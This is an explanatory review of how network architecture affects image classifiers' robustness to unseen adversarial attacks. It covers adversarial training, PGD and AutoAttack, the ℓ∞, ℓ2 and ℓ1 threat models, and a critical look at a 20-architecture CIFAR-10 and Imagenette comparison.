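# How architecture affects robustness to unseen adversarial attacks in image classifiers

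## Adversarial training, unseen attacks and the architectures compared

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. The change can be too faint for a person to notice, yet it makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. The most dependable defence so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images instead of clean ones. But a network that withstands one kind of alteration often fails against kinds that were absent from its training (unseen attacks). How badly it fails depends partly on its architecture, meaning which layers it has and how they connect.

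In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave 20 architectures the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes. In training, the attacker could change every colour value in an image, but each only slightly. Against the same kind of attack in testing, ResNet, the standard convolutional network, labelled 54.18% of images correctly, and PVTv2, a vision transformer, labelled 46.48%. They also tested the networks on an attack not used in training, which limits the total change rather than the change to each value, so the attacker can change a few values a lot. PVTv2's accuracy barely changed, at 46.14%, while ResNet's fell to 15.90%. The question is whether the two designs explain this reversal and, if so, which features are responsible.

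### The training objective

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly. An input $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the classifier gives $z$ a different label and the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most some radius ε. $z$ must also still be an image, with every colour value between 0 and 1, a condition that matters for some attacks.

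The usual formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\delta$ for the perturbation (the change to the image) and $S$ for the set of perturbations the attacker can use. The loss $L$ is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation in $S$ that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that make this highest loss as low as possible. In practice, for each batch of images, an attack searches for perturbations that raise the loss under the current weights, and then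 an ordinary training step adjusts the weights on the perturbed images.

Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation in theory, because it shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation is also a gradient for the whole min-max problem. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on their observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training. They also found that architecture matters even for the attack used in training. Small networks that learned well from clean images failed to learn under adversarial training and predicted the same class for every image.

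$S$ is the part of the objective that matters most for unseen attacks. If the loss is low for every perturbation in $S$, no attack from $S$ succeeds. The objective excludes perturbations outside $S$, so any robustness a network has to them is a by-product.

### PGD and AutoAttack

No one can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which (despite its name) climbs the loss in small steps. For an attacker with a limit ε on the change to each colour value, one step is

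$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The sign function discards the magnitudes, so every value moves by the same amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size α = 2 and a limit of ε = 8, on the scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. Four steps in one direction reach the limit, so the attack has some steps left to change direction. Their network got 87.3% of clean test images right, 56.1% under a one-step attack and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

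Those last two figures illustrate a general problem with robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced two causes of failure in PGD itself. With its fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations. And when the network is very confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can shrink to zero in floating-point arithmetic, so the attack has no direction in which to change the image.

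Croce and Hein's remedy was APGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, checks its progress at intervals, and halves the step and returns to the best point so far whenever progress stalls. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two other types of attack. One APGD version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack works by trial and error on the network's outputs, without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in nearly every case, and for 13 models the drop was over 10%.

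In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, on the kind of perturbation used in training, ResNet's accuracy fell from 54.18% under PGD to 45.40% under AutoAttack, and PVTv2's fell from 46.48% to 38.18%. PGD had overstated the robustness of both networks by eight or nine points, but ResNet was more accurate than PVTv2 under both attacks.

### What the three norms allow

Most papers use one of three norms to measure perturbations. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All perturbations up to a given radius in one norm form a ball, though only the ℓ2 ball is round (the ℓ∞ ball is a cube).

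A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change each one by up to about 0.031. Changing every value by the full amount puts the perturbation at a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, where its ℓ2 length is √3,072 × 8/255, about 1.74, and its ℓ1 length is 3,072 × 8/255, about 96. Liu and colleagues tested with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 and an ℓ1 radius of 40, so the corners lie outside both balls.

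An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.5 can also exceed the ℓ∞ limit. It can change one value by 1.0, from zero to full brightness, which is about 32 times that limit, and still change a second value by 1.0 and a third by 0.5. An ℓ1 budget of 40 allows 40 changes of 1.0, enough to change every value in 13 of the image's 1,024 pixels. If the attacker instead spreads that budget evenly over the image, each value moves by only about 3/255, well within the ℓ∞ limit, so the new threat from the ℓ1 ball comes from concentrated changes.

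The balls differ more on ImageNet, a standard large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual resolution, an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, as do other ImageNet studies. A corner of that ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, three times the ℓ2 radius, and an ℓ1 length of about 2,361, 31 times the ℓ1 radius. A change of 1.0 to one value is within the ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii but is 64 times the ℓ∞ limit.

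Training against ℓ∞ perturbations prepares a network for small changes across the whole image, whereas an ℓ1 attack can make large changes to a few pixels. Robustness to one doesn't obviously bring robustness to the other. For linear classifiers, the two conflict in an exact sense, described by dual norms. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) constructs a small artificial task in which they conflict outright. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label most of the time, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is shifted towards the label on average by a small amount $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$, where α is a constant. The weak features each carry much more noise than signal, but their sum is informative.

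A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation below 1, since no single feature can move far enough. An ℓ1 attacker can put the whole budget on that feature and flip it with just over 1. A classifier that sums the weak features is much harder to fool with an ℓ1 attack but easy to fool with an ℓ∞ attack. With $d$ = 3,072 and α = 2, for example, it is right about 98% of the time without an attack. An ℓ1 attacker needs a budget of about 111 to cancel the average sum, while an ℓ∞ attacker needs to shift each feature by only 0.036. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η and an ℓ1 radius of 2, every classifier for this task has an average error of at least one half across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

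Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that photographs differ from this toy task, and they found a milder conflict on CIFAR-10. A network trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks together (with smaller radii than those above) classified 61.1% of images correctly under both, about five points below the ceiling of 66.2% implied by the scores of networks trained on each attack separately. The two kinds of robustness were far from mutually exclusive, so failure to transfer is not a mathematical necessity on real images, and architecture could still make a difference.

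Without such joint training, the failures are large. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each against a single norm, and attacked each in all three norms, with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Norm in training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
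|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
| ℓ1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 |

The ℓ2 norm lies between ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and a model robust to either of those has some robustness to ℓ2 attacks too. Geometry partly explains this. The union of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and the ℓ1 ball of radius 12 contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only about 0.22. But a linear classifier that is robust on both balls is also robust on everything between them (their convex hull), which contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.6. Croce and Hein found that deep networks roughly match this prediction for linear classifiers.

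### Two cautions about radii and ℓ1 attacks

The ℓ∞-trained network in the table does better under ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained against because the ℓ2 radius is only 0.5. Liu and colleagues used an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, and their ℓ∞-trained ResNet scored 17.52%. Saying that a network is robust to ℓ2 attacks therefore means little without the radius.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They recommended testing each type over a range of radii, from one that barely affects training to one that either cuts accuracy heavily or confuses people, and showed that unbalanced ranges could make some attacks look stronger than they are. Some of their conclusions didn't depend on the radii. For example, training against strong elastic distortions, which bend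 the image slightly, raised accuracy against those distortions but lowered it against every other type.

The ℓ1 figures need particular caution because early ℓ1 attacks were weak. In the ℓ1 norm, PGD's steepest step changes only the colour value with the largest gradient. This is too slow for images with thousands of values, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack that updates many at once. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) then showed that earlier ℓ1 attacks wasted part of their budget and could not reach some allowed perturbations, because they first projected the perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the colour values to between 0 and 1. Projecting onto both constraints at once takes about as much computation and gives a stronger attack. Croce and Hein concluded that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness, and they added ℓ1 versions of APGD and AutoAttack.

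Liu and colleagues used plain PGD for their ℓ1 tests, and there is some evidence that this attack was weak. They report 16.46% accuracy for an ℓ∞-trained PreActResNet (a ResNet variant) at an ℓ1 radius of 40. The network in the table above, from the same family, got 6.3% under APGD at a radius of 12. A ball of radius 40 contains the ball of radius 12, so a perfect attack would do at least as much damage at the larger radius. The two networks differ in size and training, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the PVTv2 figure of 46.14% is probably best read as an upper bound. Plain PGD results can't show whether a stronger attack would narrow the gap between PVTv2 and ResNet.

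### Norm overfitting, robust overfitting and worst-case accuracy

A network shows norm overfitting when its robust accuracy is high in the norm used for training and low in others. ResNet in the opening example is a clear case. The term describes only this pattern of scores and doesn't imply a particular cause.

Robust overfitting is a different problem, despite the similar name. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it throughout with attacks in the same norm used for training. Its error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% as training continued, even though the network kept improving on attacked training images. On ImageNet, the same error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Keeping the version of the network with the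 lowest test error avoids this increase, and Rice and colleagues found that this early stopping matched the gains of most of the newer training methods.

Robust overfitting is a gap in robustness between training and test images under one attack, and norm overfitting is a gap in robustness between attacks on the same test images. A network can have either without the other. In a comparison of architectures, a design whose test robustness had peaked and then fallen before training ended would score badly for reasons unrelated to the norm. Liu and colleagues tracked training and test robustness every ten epochs (passes through the training data) to rule this out. Robust overfitting is also an unlikely explanation for ResNet's collapse under ℓ1, because ResNet scored high on the attack it was trained on.

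To compare networks over several attacks with one number, many studies use worst-case accuracy. For a classifier $f$, a set of attacks $\mathbb{A}$ and $n$ test images,

$$W(f,\mathbb{A}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{A\in\mathbb{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the classifier gets image $x_i$ right under attack $A$ and 0 if not, so an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. This measures accuracy against an attacker who can choose the most damaging attack for each image. It can't exceed the lowest accuracy on any single attack, and it is usually slightly lower because different attacks succeed on different images. Over the attacks that Liu and colleagues ran, PVTv2 has a worst-case accuracy of 33.54% and ResNet has 14.32%.

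Average accuracy over attacks would be higher than worst-case accuracy but less relevant to security. The ℓ1-trained network in the table averages 48.8% over the three norms but has a worst-case accuracy of 22.1%. Even worst-case accuracy doesn't account for attackers who blend perturbation types in one image. This seems to matter little for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, since the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained network fell only from 61.1% to 58.0% under blended attacks.

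### The architectures

The networks in these comparisons differ in how the first layers (the stem) take in the image, how later layers pass information between positions, and whether the resolution shrinks along the way.

A patch stem cuts the image into non-overlapping squares and turns each into a list of numbers, often called a token. A convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with small overlapping filters. Networks pass information between positions mainly through convolution or attention. Convolution slides a small filter with fixed weights over the image, so each position receives information only from its neighbours. In depthwise convolution, each filter handles a single channel, and other layers combine the channels. Attention computes its weights from the image and can connect distant positions. Most networks reduce resolution in stages, ending with a coarse grid of rich features,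 while isotropic networks keep the same grid from the stem to the end.

The table gives the usual ImageNet versions. For CIFAR-10's tiny images, researchers use smaller patches or less shrinking.

| Architecture | Stem | Mixing between positions | Resolution after the stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Overlapping convolution | Convolution | Shrinks in stages |
| ConvNeXt | Disjoint 4×4 patches | Depthwise convolution | Shrinks in stages |
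| Isotropic ConvNeXt | Disjoint 16×16 patches | Depthwise convolution | Constant |
| ViT, DeiT | Disjoint 16×16 patches | Attention over the whole image | Constant |
| Swin | Disjoint 4×4 patches | Attention within local windows | Shrinks in stages |
| PVTv2 | Overlapping patches | Attention over the whole image, with some depthwise convolution | Shrinks in stages |
| CoAtNet | Convolution | Convolution in early stages, attention in later ones | Shrinks in stages |

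ViT is the original vision transformer. With 16×16 patches, it turns a 224×224 image into 196 tokens, and every attention layer can relate each token to all the others. DeiT has the same basic design with a more efficient training method. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) recounts how ConvNeXt's designers changed a ResNet step by step to resemble Swin, until it outperformed Swin on ordinary ImageNet classification. The resulting network has a transformer's patch stem but no attention.

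Singh and colleagues use isotropic ConvNeXt as an intermediate between ConvNeXt and ViT. Like a ViT, it divides the image into large patches and keeps the resolution constant, but it uses depthwise convolution instead of attention. Comparing it with ViT comes close to isolating the effect of attention, and comparing it with ConvNeXt shows the effect of large patches and constant resolution.

Swin limits attention to small windows and shifts their borders from layer to layer so that information can pass between windows. PVTv2 keeps attention global but reduces the computation by having each position attend to a coarser summary of the image. CoAtNet is a hybrid in which each stage can be set to use either convolution or attention, which makes it useful for experiments.

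PVTv2 is a transformer, but its stem uses overlapping filters and its blocks contain convolutions. It also shrinks the image in stages, as ResNet does. The 30-point gap between PVTv2 and ResNet under ℓ1 attack does not isolate the effect of attention, because the two models also differ in other design choices.

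## Twenty architectures trained with one recipe on small datasets

Liu and colleagues trained 20 networks, including PVTv2 and ResNet. Comparing all 20 gives a broader test of whether transformers, as a group, withstand unseen attacks better than convolutional networks do.

Six of the 20 are purely convolutional: ResNet, three of its variants (PreActResNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt), DenseNet and VGG. VGG is an older design and lacks the shortcut connections between layers that the other five have. Liu and colleagues group the remaining 14 as transformers, though several are hybrids and two, MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, contain no attention. MLP-Mixer mixes information between positions with fully connected layers, and PoolFormer averages neighbouring positions.

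### The recipe and the tests

Augmentation, optimiser and training length all affect robustness, so Liu and colleagues tried to hold them fixed. They followed the approach of *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), an earlier benchmark by an overlapping team that compared 49 standard networks on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-sized 224×224 images.

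Every network trained for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images. The optimiser was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and slightly shrinks all weights at each step. The training attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using 15 steps per batch on CIFAR-10 and 20 on Imagenette. Training on CIFAR-10 also used AutoAugment, a fixed policy of image distortions such as rotations and colour shifts. Training on Imagenette used only random crops, flips and colour changes, because adversarially trained transformers converge badly on that dataset with stronger augmentation.

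The recipe was not identical for all twenty architectures. Liu and colleagues' appendix lists a learning rate of 0.001 for all the convolutional networks but 0.00025 for some of the transformers. A shared recipe can also suit one family better than another. Tang and colleagues had trained their convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent, the traditional choice, and used AdamW only for transformers and MLP-Mixers, which fail to train without it. Liu and colleagues used AdamW for every architecture, including the convolutional networks.

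The team tested the models with PGD in all three norms and AutoAttack in ℓ∞ only. The radii on CIFAR-10 were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 40 for ℓ1. On Imagenette they were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 8 for ℓ2 and 1,600 for ℓ1. Worst-case accuracy here covers all four attacks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows eight of the 20 networks, in order of worst-case accuracy. All figures are percentages, and clean accuracy is accuracy without an attack.

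| Architecture | Clean | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 (PGD) | ℓ1 (PGD) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet | 77.73 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
| ViT | 78.76 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| VGG | 84.30 | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
| Swin | 80.44 | 41.31 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 |
| WideResNet | 89.54 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
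| ResNet | 87.92 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
| CvT | 73.76 | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

Apart from CvT, the networks that do best on the attack used in training tend to do worst on unseen ones. Six of the top seven networks under ℓ∞ AutoAttack are convolutional, but the best of these six in worst-case accuracy, VGG, ranks ninth out of 20. The six average 17.9% worst-case accuracy, compared with 25.3% for the other 14.

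Liu and colleagues concluded that architecture strongly affects how well ℓ∞ training carries over to other attacks. In their view, transformers generalise, while convolutional networks, especially ResNets, overfit the ℓ∞ attack. They proposed that attention helps by encouraging sparse weights, which generalise better. They also suggested that PVTv2 and CoAtNet performed best because, compared with the other transformers, they have more attention blocks relative to convolutions, use global attention instead of local windows, and process the image at several resolutions.

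There is a good deal of support for the general claim. PVTv2 has the highest worst-case accuracy in every set of small-dataset experiments that the team ran. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, they trained six of the networks and got the same pattern. PVTv2 scored 18.08% in the worst case, CoAtNet 17.09% and ViT 14.92%, while WideResNet scored 11.87% and ResNet 8.59%. On the trained attack, ResNet was again ahead of PVTv2, by 24.02% to 19.44% under AutoAttack. (The advantage does seem to shrink with more data, to under five points between a ViT and a ResNet on full ImageNet.)

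Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. The team compared three pairs with similar numbers of weights on CIFAR-10:

| Convolutional network | Weights (millions) | Worst case | Counterpart | Weights (millions) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 9.12 | 12.18 | ViT | 9.78 | 29.24 |
| ResNet | 23.52 | 14.32 | ViTAE | 23.18 | 28.13 |
| DenseNet | 1.12 | 19.48 | MLP-Mixer | 0.68 | 27.42 |

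The Imagenette versions of these networks also happen to match in size within each pair, and the convolutional network again does worse in all three comparisons. ViTAE, a transformer with added convolutions, scores 50.31% against ResNet's 0.21%. MLP-Mixer doesn't fit the proposed cause well because it has no attention. Both attention-free networks in the transformer group ranked above every convolutional network on CIFAR-10, so attention can't be necessary for that result.

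Liu and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to label perturbed images correctly, while TRADES trains it to label clean images correctly and penalizes differences between its predictions for the clean and perturbed versions. ResNet's worst-case accuracy rose from 14.32% to 21.62% and WideResNet's from 20.88% to 28.12%, while PVTv2's rose only from 33.54% to 35.63%. The ranking stayed broadly similar, with PVTv2 first and ResNet eighteenth, which they took as confirmation.

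Changing the training objective closed more than a quarter of the gap between ResNet and PVTv2 in robustness to unseen attacks. Of two other hybrids, CeiT gained almost 12 points from the same change and LeViT lost six. These effects within single architectures are comparable in size to many of the differences between architectures in the first table. ResNet's accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack also rose by 3.6 points, while its clean accuracy fell by 2.9. Robustness to the trained attack and to unseen attacks can therefore improve together.

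### Exceptions to the family pattern

Some individual results fit the family explanation poorly. On CIFAR-10, VGG narrowly beats Swin and also beats LeViT, MobileViT, BoTNet, CeiT and CvT, all of which contain attention. The six convolutional networks range from 12.18% to 25.32%, a wider spread than the gap between the two group averages. The other 14 networks span almost 25 points.

CvT's results are the oddest. It ranks last on CIFAR-10, last of the six on CIFAR-100 and last under TRADES, but third on Imagenette, with a worst-case accuracy of 48.60%. Like PVTv2, it combines overlapping convolutional stems with attention and shrinks the image in stages. If those features made PVTv2 robust on CIFAR-10, they should have helped CvT too. Differences in code may explain the discrepancy. Many of these architectures have no official version for CIFAR-10's small images, so Liu and colleagues mainly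 used unofficial implementations, and a network's CIFAR-10 and Imagenette versions can differ in more than scale.

Much of the rest of the ranking also changes on Imagenette. VGG comes fourth with 44.68%, just ahead of CoAtNet, and WideResNet comes eighth with 42.50%. Plain ViT drops from third on CIFAR-10 to thirteenth with 31.75%, and Swin scores 32.41%. For worst-case accuracy, the rank correlation between the two datasets is only about 0.35, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

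The group averages still favour the transformers on Imagenette, by 38.9% to 23.8%. On both datasets, PVTv2 does best, ViTAE does well, and ResNet, PreActResNet and ResNeXt do badly, but these results don't support a general rule about transformers. The tables give one figure per network and don't show how much it would vary with retraining, so small differences, such as the one between VGG and Swin, mean little.

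### Underfitting

A network underfits when it hasn't learned its training task well. A network that has barely learned to withstand ℓ∞ attacks has presumably had less opportunity to overfit to that norm, so its scores in the three norms may be close together for that reason alone. If the shared recipe left transformers less well trained than convolutional networks, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of architecture from that of underfitting.

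The CIFAR-10 results suggest that training on small datasets may put transformers at a disadvantage. The six convolutional networks have the six highest clean accuracies after adversarial training. Even with ordinary training, ViT reached only 86.73%, against 95.60% for ResNet. Transformers have no built-in preference for local patterns and usually need more data to learn them. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar drop for a larger ViT on CIFAR-10 under every adversarial training method tried, and attributes it partly to severe underfitting.

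The training records also suggest that at least BoTNet, a ResNet with attention in its last stage, would have benefited from longer training. To check for robust overfitting, Liu and colleagues reported accuracy under the training attack at ten-epoch intervals for BoTNet and WideResNet. The records rule out robust overfitting in both networks. BoTNet ended with 43.79% accuracy on training images and 47.64% on test images. Test accuracy is unusually high relative to training accuracy here, probably in part because the training images were heavily augmented, but both figures were still rising when training stopped.

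Across all 20 networks on CIFAR-10, higher clean accuracy is weakly associated with lower worst-case accuracy (rank correlation about −0.35). The correlation strengthens to about −0.71 without CeiT and CvT, which do badly on everything. This stronger correlation describes the other 18 networks, but it is not a fair test of the relationship because the exclusion was chosen after the results were known.

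A better check is to compare networks that are equally robust to the trained attack. VGG (purely convolutional), MobileViT (a hybrid) and Swin (a transformer) all score between 41.3% and 41.7% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and their worst-case accuracies are also close, at 25.32%, 24.41% and 25.04%. Other pairs with similar AutoAttack accuracy differ much more in the worst case. BoTNet and ResNeXt are within 0.3 points of each other under AutoAttack, but BoTNet has almost twice the worst-case accuracy (23.15% against 12.18%). CoAtNet and LeViT are practically tied under AutoAttack but seven points apart in the worst case. Robustness to the ℓ∞ attack therefore explains only some of the differences in worst-case accuracy.

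The most informative evidence comes from a follow-up on Imagenette, in which Liu and colleagues retrained four networks with what they called optimal settings. They added AutoAugment and, to keep training stable, gradually raised the attack's radius and number of steps over the first 20 epochs. In the table, "shared" is the original recipe and "improved" is the new one.

| Architecture and recipe | Clean | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 (PGD) | ℓ1 (PGD) | Worst case |
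|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2, shared | 85.41 | 58.53 | 57.05 | 56.39 | 52.68 |
| PVTv2, improved | 90.62 | 61.95 | 60.55 | 60.92 | 56.50 |
| CoAtNet, shared | 89.62 | 57.84 | 50.28 | 45.94 | 43.89 |
| CoAtNet, improved | 91.94 | 61.90 | 55.05 | 49.68 | 47.94 |
| WideResNet, shared | 76.11 | 46.70 | 46.86 | 46.91 | 42.50 |
| WideResNet, improved | 88.54 | 59.63 | 21.27 | 5.71 | 5.68 |
| ResNet, shared | 81.77 | 54.29 | 6.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
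| ResNet, improved | 84.83 | 55.00 | 18.45 | 4.60 | 4.58 |

Under the shared recipe, WideResNet had almost the same accuracy in all three norms, so it looked like a convolutional network that generalised well. Better training raised its clean accuracy by 12 points and its ℓ∞ accuracy by 13, but its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 46.91% to 5.71%. The earlier similarity across norms came from underfitting. Liu and colleagues describe the new results as much like the earlier ones and don't mention the ℓ1 drop, although it changes how one should interpret every other network with low clean accuracy in their tables.

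Retraining raised PVTv2's clean accuracy by five points and its worst-case accuracy to 56.50%. PVTv2 and WideResNet were then within about two points of each other both without an attack and under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, but their worst-case accuracies differed by 51 points, a gap that underfitting can't explain.

Low ℓ∞ accuracy does not explain PVTv2's original result on Imagenette either. Under the shared recipe, PreActResNet had slightly higher clean and ℓ∞ accuracy than PVTv2, but its worst-case accuracy was 2.50%. VGG was within half a point of PVTv2 on both measures and scored 44.68% in the worst case, much closer to PVTv2 than to PreActResNet. Since VGG and PreActResNet are both convolutional, the collapse under ℓ1 attack on this dataset looks more like a trait of ResNets than of convolution in general.

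The follow-up included only four networks, so the rest of the ranking remains uncertain. ViT's clean accuracy on Imagenette was 74.01%, lower than WideResNet's before retraining. A better-trained ViT might keep its even scores, as PVTv2 did, or lose them. The same is true of Swin and PoolFormer, whose clean accuracies were 72.80% and 63.74%. Better training doesn't always reduce robustness to unseen attacks, as ResNet's small gains in the table show. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues found that changes to architecture and training scheme helped even more against unseen attacks than against the attack used in training.

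### The size of the test radii

All of these comparisons depend on ℓ1 and ℓ2 tests with unusually large radii. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used about three times the common radii of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Their Imagenette radii match those that Tang and colleagues had labelled "large" in a benchmark whose "middle" radii were 2 for ℓ2 and 400 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 radius of 1,600 is about 27 times the 60 that Croce and Hein used for ImageNet. It lets an attacker completely replace about 533 pixels, or 1% of the image.

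The study tested only one large radius for each norm, so we can't tell whether the networks would rank the same way at a smaller one. Kang and colleagues had recommended testing over a range of radii for this reason. Using large radii isn't wrong in itself, and it doesn't obviously favour one architecture.

The ℓ1 scores at these radii give more reason to suspect a weak attack. Croce and Hein trained a PreActResNet specifically against ℓ1 attacks of radius 12. Under ℓ1 APGD, it classified 61.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at that radius and 50.6% at 16. PVTv2 had no ℓ1 training, yet its reported accuracy at a radius of 40 is 46.14%. It seems unlikely that a transformer would be that much more robust.

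### Why PGD is weak in ℓ1

The difficult part of a PGD step in ℓ1 is deciding how many colour values to change at once. Changing only the value with the largest gradient is slow and ignores the limits on colour. For example, a value of 0.7 can rise by only 0.3 before it reaches full brightness. Croce and Hein showed that the best single step within these limits pushes the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out. For a random image of CIFAR-10's size and a budget of 12, this changes about 25 of the roughly 3,000 values on average.

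The exact number depends on the image and the gradient, and a bad choice weakens the attack enormously. SLIDE, the ℓ1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, changes a fixed share of the values at each step, 1% by default. Croce and Hein tried other shares on a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks:

| ℓ1 attack, radius 12 | Accuracy of the ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| SLIDE, changing 0.1% of values per step | 34.0 |
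| SLIDE, changing 1% | 14.2 |
| SLIDE, changing 10% | 59.4 |
| APGD | 8.0 |
| AutoAttack | 4.9 |

The same network can appear to have 59.4% or 4.9% robust accuracy at the same radius. The best share of values for SLIDE to change also differed between networks. APGD avoids this choice by changing 20% of the values at first, then adjusting the share to match the best perturbation so far. It also searches within three times the allowed radius and then twice, where high-loss points are easier to reach, before searching within the allowed radius. With 25 steps, it was stronger than the older attacks were with 100.

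*AttackBench* (2024), a later comparison of 102 attack implementations, scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest successful perturbations found by any attack, with 100% as a perfect score. On CIFAR-10, a standard implementation of PGD scored 55.6% in ℓ1, while APGD scored 90.9%. But in ℓ∞, PGD was among the five best attacks. An evaluation that uses the same PGD for every norm therefore tests ℓ1 robustness much less thoroughly than robustness in the trained norm, which makes robustness seem to transfer better than it does.

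The error varied a lot between networks in Croce and Hein's tests, so it can change how they rank. Replacing SLIDE with AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of one WideResNet by four points and that of a ResNet-50 by 18. A DenseNet whose defence hides its gradients scored higher than a PreActResNet under SLIDE (33.3% against 32.3%) but lower under AutoAttack (16.9% against 24.0%). All 12 CIFAR-10 networks in these tests were convolutional, so the tests don't show how large the error would be for a transformer.

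Liu and colleagues' ℓ1 attack may have missed the most damaging perturbations. In Croce and Hein's three-norm comparison, the ℓ1 attack did far more harm to the ℓ∞-trained ResNet than the ℓ2 attack did. Liu and colleagues roughly tripled both radii, yet 15 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks did better under ℓ1 than under ℓ2. One would expect this from an attack that spreads its changes too thinly. A perturbation that spreads an ℓ1 budget of 40 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of only 0.72, less than half the ℓ2 radius in the same study, so it is only a milder version of the ℓ2 test.

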